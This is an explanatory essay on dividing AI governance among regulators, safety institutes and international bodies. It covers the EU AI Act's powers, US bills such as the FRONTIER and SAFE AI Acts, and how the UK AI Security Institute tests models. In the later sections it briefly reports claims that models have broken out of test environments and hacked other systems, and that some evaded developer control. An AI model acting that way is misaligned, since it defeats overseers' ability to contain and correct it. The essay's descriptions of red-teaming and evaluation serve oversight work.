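# Dividing AI Governance Between Regulators, Safety Institutes and International Bodies

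## The three roles and why they are separated

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) divide the work among three kinds of body. Domestic regulators decide which systems companies may release and on what terms. Safety institutes and other evaluators supply technical findings. International bodies agree on norms that they hope countries will follow. To see why the work is divided this way, consider how to decide whether a company may release a newly trained frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached).

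That question contains three others. The first is the factual question of what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. The second is who has the authority to tell the company yes or no. The third is what tests and precautions other governments will expect, since the model will soon have users in many countries.

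Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose testers find that novices complete a few more steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model than with a search engine. A government could allow the release, limit it to vetted laboratories, or refuse it, and each choice would be compatible with the test result. A lawful refusal also would not show that the testers had measured correctly.

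### Legitimacy and evidence

Legitimacy is the accepted right of a body to make decisions that bind others. A body usually has it because a law created it and because it answers to voters, a parliament or courts. Evidence means findings about what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards can make a model with dangerous abilities fairly safe in the form the company sells. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based forum of governments, companies and researchers, recommends in its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that evaluators report harmful capabilities separately from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

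Having better evidence does not by itself give a body the right to decide. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies his point to government by a superintelligent machine, and it applies equally to a laboratory of human experts. The paper also discusses John Rawls, who holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. On that view, a body's record of finding flaws in models does not make its power legitimate.

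Other theories, such as Joseph Raz's, are less strict. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them, and people can judge this from its track record without understanding its reasoning. On this view, an evaluator that was right year after year might earn some claim to obedience. But the oldest safety institutes are only about three years old and have had little time to build such a record, so for now Raz's argument probably supports listening to them more than obeying them.

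Legitimacy also depends partly on evidence. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), an article on the power of AI systems and their makers, people recognise governance as legitimate when it appears "reasoned, authored, and answerable". A regulator that blocked a model and could not explain why would be identifiable and open to challenge in court, but the company could fairly call the order arbitrary.

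### What each body does

A regulator is a public body with legal power to impose duties on companies and punish breaches. Its decisions can include granting or withholding an authorisation, the official permission a company must obtain before it trains, releases or uses a system. It can also restrict a use, impose a fine, or order a recall, which obliges a company to withdraw a system already on the market. It answers to the legislature that gave it these powers and to the courts that can overturn its orders. It may not act outside its statute, and under a strict division of roles it may not produce or adjust the findings on which it acts.

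The safety institute is a newer kind of organisation, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and advises government, usually without powers over companies. It mainly produces evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. It also writes guidance on how to test. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task. An institute answers to the government that funds it and, less formally, to other scientists who can check its methods.

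The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions and will not designate any system as safe. There is a technical reason not to call a system safe: testers may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, so a clean result is weak evidence that a danger is absent.

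Private evaluators can do the same work. When a public authority licenses or designates one to check AI systems against stated criteria, it becomes an independent verification organisation. It answers to that authority but also has to keep the business of whoever pays for its work.

International bodies produce soft law, meaning principles, codes and guidance that state what should be done but create no legally enforceable duty. They answer to their member states, which can weaken a text or decline to sign it, and they have no authority to give companies orders. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, wrote in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) that the influence of such institutions comes from "coordination and legitimacy, not enforcement". This legitimacy is narrower than a regulator's. Almost every state belongs to the United Nations (UN) and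 accepts its right to convene governments and recommend principles, but very few would accept its right to bind companies on their own territory.

### The case for separation

The argument for separating the roles begins with each body's limits. Regulators lack technical staff. Testing a frontier model takes researchers whom AI companies also want to hire and whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) argues that the early institutes benefited from being small, expert and free of the procedures that surround budgets, welfare payments and political appointments. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher. The power to impose fines or bans would have brought back much of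 that procedure, because anyone a public body can punish is entitled to a fair process. According to the paper, lacking such powers also spared the institutes some of the politics of an economically important industry. Separating measurement from decisions was already a familiar idea in risk regulation, dating back at least to a 1983 US report on risk assessment.

This explains why someone other than the regulator might do the testing, but not why the tester should be a state body. The UK government's reason, given in 2023, was that evaluations that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

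Evaluators have no public mandate. The people who would bear the consequences of a release have had no say in who runs the tests, and tests do not measure how much danger those people would accept in return for a useful product. An institute without powers also tends to depend on a body that has them. Araujo and colleagues think government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, because companies that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. If so, voluntary testing works partly because governments could credibly make it compulsory.

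International bodies lack power over companies because states will not give it to them. Marwala considers a single global regulator unlikely because AI matters too much in geopolitics for governments to surrender control. The United States has explicitly made resisting foreign regulation part of its testing institute's job. The institute's duties, listed under its current name on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

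A larger role for the UN also raises objections of principle. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, argue that the UN decides too slowly for such a changeable field and that expanding its role could give undue weight to non-democratic states. Both work on AI for the Israeli government, though they write in a personal capacity. Reforming the UN might meet their objections, but a government that wants to protect its own companies would resist even a fast, democratic world regulator.

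### The origin of the safety institutes, 2023 to 2025

The institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework". At the time, very few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. The companies that built the systems did most of the testing, and no outsider could verify the results.

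The United States announced its own institute in the same month and placed it within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave and define them as governmental, technical bodies that concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They differed a good deal in size and ambition. By late 2024 Britain had committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The Japanese institute said it would conduct no research and development, and planned to draw on evaluations from its foreign partners.

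At the Seoul summit in May 2024, political leaders agreed to link AI safety institutes in an international network. The European Union (EU) joined through its AI Office, which evaluates general-purpose models much as an institute does. Unlike the other initial members, which could only advise, the AI Office also enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that supply those models.

In 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put national security and crime at the centre of the institute's work and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the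 network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The priorities changed more than the type of institution. The American centre took its present name, CAISSI, in October 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Its page still describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the centre still has no power to forbid a release.

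### Self-regulation and the single regulator

One of two simpler ways to organise the same work is self-regulation, in which the company tests its own model, decides whether to release it and chooses which standard to follow. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary framework of this sort at the White House in September 2026. President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

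Self-regulation has an advantage, as the World Internet Conference concedes, because companies know most about how they developed, tested and deployed a model. But everyone else must then trust both the company's findings and its judgement that those findings permit a release. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes private firms that set the rules of speech and access for millions of people as holding "power without recognized authorship". A company that decides by itself how much biological risk the public will run is in much the same position.

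A single regulator would do both the testing and the deciding. In American car safety, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Among AI bodies, the EU's AI Office comes closest to this model. Such a regulator can act on its findings without having to persuade another organisation, which is a large part of the case for a single body, but it also judges the quality of its own evidence. Its rules still apply only within its jurisdiction, so they don't settle what other countries will expect.

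### A model that no country has in full

The three-part arrangement is a model assembled from proposals and partial practice, and no country runs all of it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) assigns regulation to national governments and independent evaluation to research institutions, within a framework centred on the UN. The following year's report keeps a similar division and calls for evaluators to disclose their uncertainties and conflicts of interest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs national regulation with an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such an agency would have far more than soft law at its disposal, so the proposals disagree about the international body's role.

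Practice is even patchier. Britain has a comparatively well-funded institute but no dedicated AI law under which a regulator could act on its findings. The EU has a regulator that also carries out evaluations. The American federal government has a testing centre and voluntary commitments. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had them for mitigating risks and controlling deployment. The sample is small, and the assessment captures which arrangements exist on paper better than how good they are. Still, the pattern is plausible, because joining an international forum is much easier for a government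 than building a laboratory or blocking a product.

Where institutes do exist, they have been moving closer to political decision-makers. In July 2026 the British government abolished its technology department and moved AI policy, along with its dealings with the AI Security Institute, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). Two months later it appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, giving her one role in providing evidence and another in policy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

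In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the US administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. By November, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press in the story carried by ABC News. At that point the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and perhaps more money. It currently receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

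## How regulators authorise, restrict and recall AI systems

A safety institute can warn that a model is dangerous, but only a body with enforcement power can make the company act on the warning. Enforcement power is the legal authority to compel information, order changes, impose fines or stop an activity. Requirements range from mild ones, such as telling the regulator that a model exists, to strict ones, such as recalling a product that people already use.

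| Power | What usually triggers it | What the company must supply | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The model crosses a threshold, often of computing power | The model's identity and the facts that put it over the threshold | A fine, or the regulator classifies the model itself |
| Disclosure | A new release, a serious incident or a request from the regulator | Safety plans, test results, incident reports | A fine or a lawsuit |
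| Approval before release | The company's wish to release | An application with evidence about risks and safeguards | The release is illegal |
| Conditions on use | A finding that some uses or users are too risky | Proof that it has limited access or added safeguards | A fine or suspension |
| Suspension | Urgent danger, or a breach of an earlier order | Proof that use has stopped, then a plan to fix the problem | Daily fines, sometimes prosecution |
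| Recall | A danger or breach in a product already on the market | A record of who has the model, and proof that they can no longer use it | Fines, or orders to the firms that host or distribute it |

Few laws contain all six powers, and a regulator does not have to use them in order. Notification and disclosure give the regulator information but let the company decide whether to release a model. Approval gives that decision to the regulator. Under a disclosure law, a model goes on sale even if the regulator does nothing, so an understaffed agency will be too permissive. The same agency will be too slow under an approval law, because a model cannot be released until the agency acts.

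Conditional authorisation suits a model whose danger depends on who uses it. A regulator might let vetted laboratories use the full model while the public gets a version that refuses to answer detailed questions about pathogens.

A model is easy to suspend or recall when it runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off every user at once. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. The authority did not need an AI law to do this, but its complaints were about privacy and children, and such complaints are much easier to establish than a claim that a model has a dangerous capability.

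### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, every power in the table over general-purpose models except approval. A company can therefore launch such a model in Europe without asking anyone's permission.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must first notify the Commission, within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model without notification from the developer, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

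The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, since a newer model can match an older one that took far more computation to train. But it is useful as a trigger for regulation because a developer can calculate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

A developer above the threshold must evaluate its model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 91, the Commission can check compliance by demanding the documents the Act requires the developer to keep and any further information needed for the check. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends a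 request. If the documents leave doubts about compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

Article 93 contains the stronger measures. The Commission can tell a developer to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright, or to reduce a risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also reaches customers who already have the model.

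Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The article does not repeat that condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A company facing a recall would probably argue in court that the harsher measure cannot require less evidence than the milder one.

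Many cases may end before that stage, because a developer can offer commitments during the structured dialogue, such as switching off a feature until it has better safeguards. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the case.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, ignores a request for documents, denies access for an evaluation or fails to carry out an Article 93 measure, even though the Act calls these measures "requests". The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

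The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to EU digital law, did not change these dates. It mainly changed the AI Act by postponing the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin in August 2028. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of more of the systems that developers build on their own models.

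Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used those powers in their first four months. Article 91 does not oblige it to announce a request for documents, and it can settle a problem privately through a structured dialogue. A recall or a large fine would be much easier to notice.

### China, South Korea and California

China comes closer to requiring approval. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Registration is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because officials review the application and can send it back. The company describes its training data and safeguards and supplies the results of its own tests. The technical standard behind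 the process calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. A company that launches without registering risks an order to suspend the service.

The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so a government can evidently review AI products in large numbers before launch. But the standard mostly covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and the rights of individuals, so passing it gives little indication of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company develops and keeps in-house.

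South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small won't deter a frontier developer, so any that comply will do so to stay on good terms with the government and their customers in Korea.

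California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

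SB 53 gives officials no power to approve or stop a model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this in *Trust but Verify* as a way to act while the evidence is still poor. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies ways to check. The information can support stricter rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, these state laws share core priorities with international approaches, and a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks.

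Under the disclosure law, a company could report truthfully that its new model is dangerous and still release it, as long as its own framework allowed the release. In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state go beyond disclosure and set baseline standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups their recommendations with federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns.

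### Three proposals in the US Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would let the federal government block dangerous AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in what the government would have to establish before it could block a model.

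#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version in November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Some provisions have changed, including one in the July bill that would have barred states from adding their own rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The July bill is still useful because it sets out an emergency power step by step.

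The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary found in writing that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

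The Secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A final order would need the full written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for each violation would be up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A company that defied a final order for all 90 days could owe $900 million for a single violation, similar to the maximum EU fine for the €30 billion company above.

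The emergency order is a serious but narrow power. The July bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so a model that made an attack somewhat more likely over the next few years might not qualify. The order would also be the only way any federal body could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That protects companies from improvised orders, but it removes other legal routes an official might need if the definition proved too narrow. Bureau of AI questions whether anyone knows what evidence should trigger a shutdown under this kind of power, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The July bill partly addresses this by giving a licensed evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

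Outside an emergency, the bill mainly requires companies to write safety frameworks, publish information and submit to audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, even the November version contains no binding federal safety standards. The provisions for administering the bill also look sparse. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text creates the official responsible for most of this work in a single line of its definitions.

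#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would be able to keep an unapproved model off the market without showing that disaster was close. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff (2026) had called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and for a law making them compulsory, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

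Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the federal reviews of new frontier models that the White House set up by executive order are formally voluntary. A company may feel it has little choice but to take part, but it has no licence that the government could revoke and receives no formal refusal that it could appeal against. A statute would give the government firmer power and give companies clearer rights.

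#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before the companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous, a lower bar than imminent catastrophe. A separate emergency power would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

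The draft would also regulate how companies develop AI. The federal testing centre at NIST now advises and tests, but under the draft it could order a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. None of the other laws and bills described here grants a comparable power.

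The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem. Several generations of models could appear in that time, and the government could order a model stopped but would not yet have the routine testing it needs to decide when to do so.

None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form this year. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. So far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

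### Where recall fails

A recall works best when the maker knows where every copy of a product is. Carmakers can write to registered owners, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. To guarantee that developers keep this ability, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

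A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") it has published so that anyone can copy and run the model. The developer can delete its own files, and a regulator can order large hosting sites to do the same. Neither can delete the copies on private computers, and anyone who has a copy can modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and pass it on. A recall order would still make the model harder to find and might deter businesses from using it, but it would do little to stop the few people most determined to misuse it. The same problem arises when a model's weights are stolen.

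The time to control open-weight models is before publication. The July FRONTIER Act partly reflects this. It lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model before or when it released the weights. But a report published on the same day as the weights comes too late for anyone to act on it. An approval law would suit open-weight models better than a recall law, though more would depend on the approval decision, since a mistake would be permanent.

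A second gap concerns unreleased models. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, to write software and conduct research, and a model that gets out of control in that time can do damage. When introducing the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups said AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for more examination both before internal deployment and before release.

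A power to withdraw products from the market does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The EU's AI Act largely excludes research, testing and development before release. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use but cannot order a company to stop. The July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both cover internal use, the first through emergency orders and the second through prior testing. To use such powers, an agency would have to learn about the danger from the company, an evaluator or a whistleblower, because there would be no customers to report it.

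The third problem is enforcing orders against developers in other countries. An order works when the company has staff, assets or revenue that the regulator can reach. The EU tries to gain this reach by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open-source models, but a company with no European business to protect can ignore the requirement.

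Italy ran into several of these limits in January 2025, when its data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. However, DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still download them or use the model through other companies' services. In such cases a regulator has to act on local intermediaries such as app stores, cloud providers and the businesses that use the model. This can keep a foreign model out of hospitals and banks, but it offers little protection against an attack launched from abroad with the same model.

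### Delay and entrenchment

Because recall can fail, there is a case for requiring approval before release. The main objection is that approval would slow useful products and protect the largest companies from competition.

Delay is an important objection to requiring approval before release. Leading developers bring out several models a year, so a review of a few months could take up much of the period in which a model is better than its rivals. Officials also have an incentive to hold models back, because they would be publicly blamed for approving one that caused a disaster, while patients would probably never find out that they had lost out because a model that would have sped up medical research was delayed. Delay can also reduce safety, for example when a new model is better at finding software flaws and the people who defend hospitals and power grids have to wait for it.

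The argument about competition is based on fixed costs. A company with thousands of employees can afford a department to prepare applications, but a new rival may not be able to. Companies also worry about audits, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry resistance to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

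Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can exempt small companies. Congressman Franklin, who backed the July FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it covered only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, not startups. The bill's text largely supports this. Continuous oversight by an independent verification organisation would apply only to developers with gross revenues above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, and companies of that size can pay for an audit.

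These thresholds have a weakness, because a developer must pass both tests. A laboratory could spend $5 billion on a frontier model and owe only the lightest duties if its revenue were below $50 million. Its model could be as dangerous as one from a company with a billion customers. The emergency power would still cover it, but the government would know less about the laboratory's work. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Protecting newcomers conflicts to some extent with covering every dangerous model, and the bill favours newcomers.

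One frontier developer's blueprint from June 2026, examined in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require evaluation before release but let the release go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Even a completed evaluation could not block a release. A rule like that protects the company from delays by a slow agency but puts the public at greater risk, since a government could weaken the whole system just by underfunding the evaluator. It would be safer to let the regulator extend the deadline when early tests showed a serious danger, and to allow limited use by vetted customers in the meantime.

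The blueprint is also some evidence against the claim that approval would mainly serve the largest companies, since one would expect companies that benefited from approval to ask for it, and this developer asked for evaluation without a veto. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn also leans away from approval. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Two documents are not much evidence, and a company can dislike a rule that would keep its rivals out, but they suggest that the largest developers expect approval to harm them more than it would protect them.

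The competition argument is therefore fairly weak against a system that covers only the few most capable models, but much stronger against licensing AI products in general. The argument about delay applies in both cases. Its strength depends on how long a competent review would take, and China's experience with content tests offers little guidance on how long it takes to rule out that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

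## How safety institutes test models and obtain access

How long a competent review takes and how much it reveals depend on which tests the reviewers run and how much of the model the developer lets them see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described its methods in some detail, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has stopped publishing its research, so a British evaluation is easier to follow from start to finish.

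### The agreement and the test plan

AISI and CAISI have no power to demand an unreleased model, so both rely on agreements for pre-deployment access, which lets an outside evaluator test a model before its release. The British arrangement dates from the second day of the Bletchley summit, where, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, several governments and the leading companies recognised that they should work together to test the next generation of models. By the spring of 2024 AISI had tested one frontier model before release, and by February 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The American institute signed agreements with the same two companies in August 2024.

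AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because a developer that recorded the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or accidentally, and the questions would then measure memory rather than ability. Developers worry about leaks of an unreleased product, so AISI gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name and shows the material only to staff who need it. Security may be looser elsewhere. The British defence think tank RUSI held three workshops with 39 experts and found no standard procedure for ending evaluators' access, so some evaluators may keep it indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

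AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote before it changed its name, describes how it planned its tests. It chose models that it expected to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide, and admitted that this could miss other dangerous systems. The main risk areas it chose at the time were help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, agents that act with little human oversight, effects on people and society, and weak safeguards. It favoured harms that could be very large, and subjects such as weapons, on which governments have knowledge that outsiders lack.

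For each risk, AISI tries to work out how a capability could lead to actual harm. A novice who wanted to make a pathogen would need a plan, materials, laboratory skill and a way to find out why an experiment failed. Evaluators can test whether the model helps with each of these. They should use the model as a novice would, because a virologist would know which questions to ask and get more out of it. When a step is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use a stand-in, such as a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Their conclusion is reliable only to the extent that the stand-in resembles the real step.

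AISI eventually wants to state in advance which test results would count as crossing each capability threshold. It already drafts much of its report before it receives the model, including the methods, the scoring and the general form of the headline claims. This saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for the testers to pick the analysis that gives the most striking answer after seeing the results. The testers leave the final prompts and settings open because these must suit each model.

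### The tests

Automated tests come first because they are quick and can cover many subjects. AISI has private question sets on chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Another language model marks the answers using experts' marking schemes, and AISI calibrates these marks against those of human experts. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), people with doctorates scored 38% on the biology questions. The best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%.

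Other automated tests involve agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In a typical cyber test, an agent has to find a "flag", a short piece of text hidden in a computer system. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network, where the agent must find a series of flags marking the stages of an attack. Dividing the attack into stages lets testers see how close a model is to completing it.

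A high score on the question sets shows that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not that a person could use it. AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. They may work through the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how much the model helps. Specialists can follow up on a half-useful answer, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. But the work is slow, and AISI usually tries each scenario only once, so it learns little about how often a model would help.

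An uplift study measures more directly what a person gains from a model. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. According to AISI, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, it would imply a success rate of about 54% with a model.

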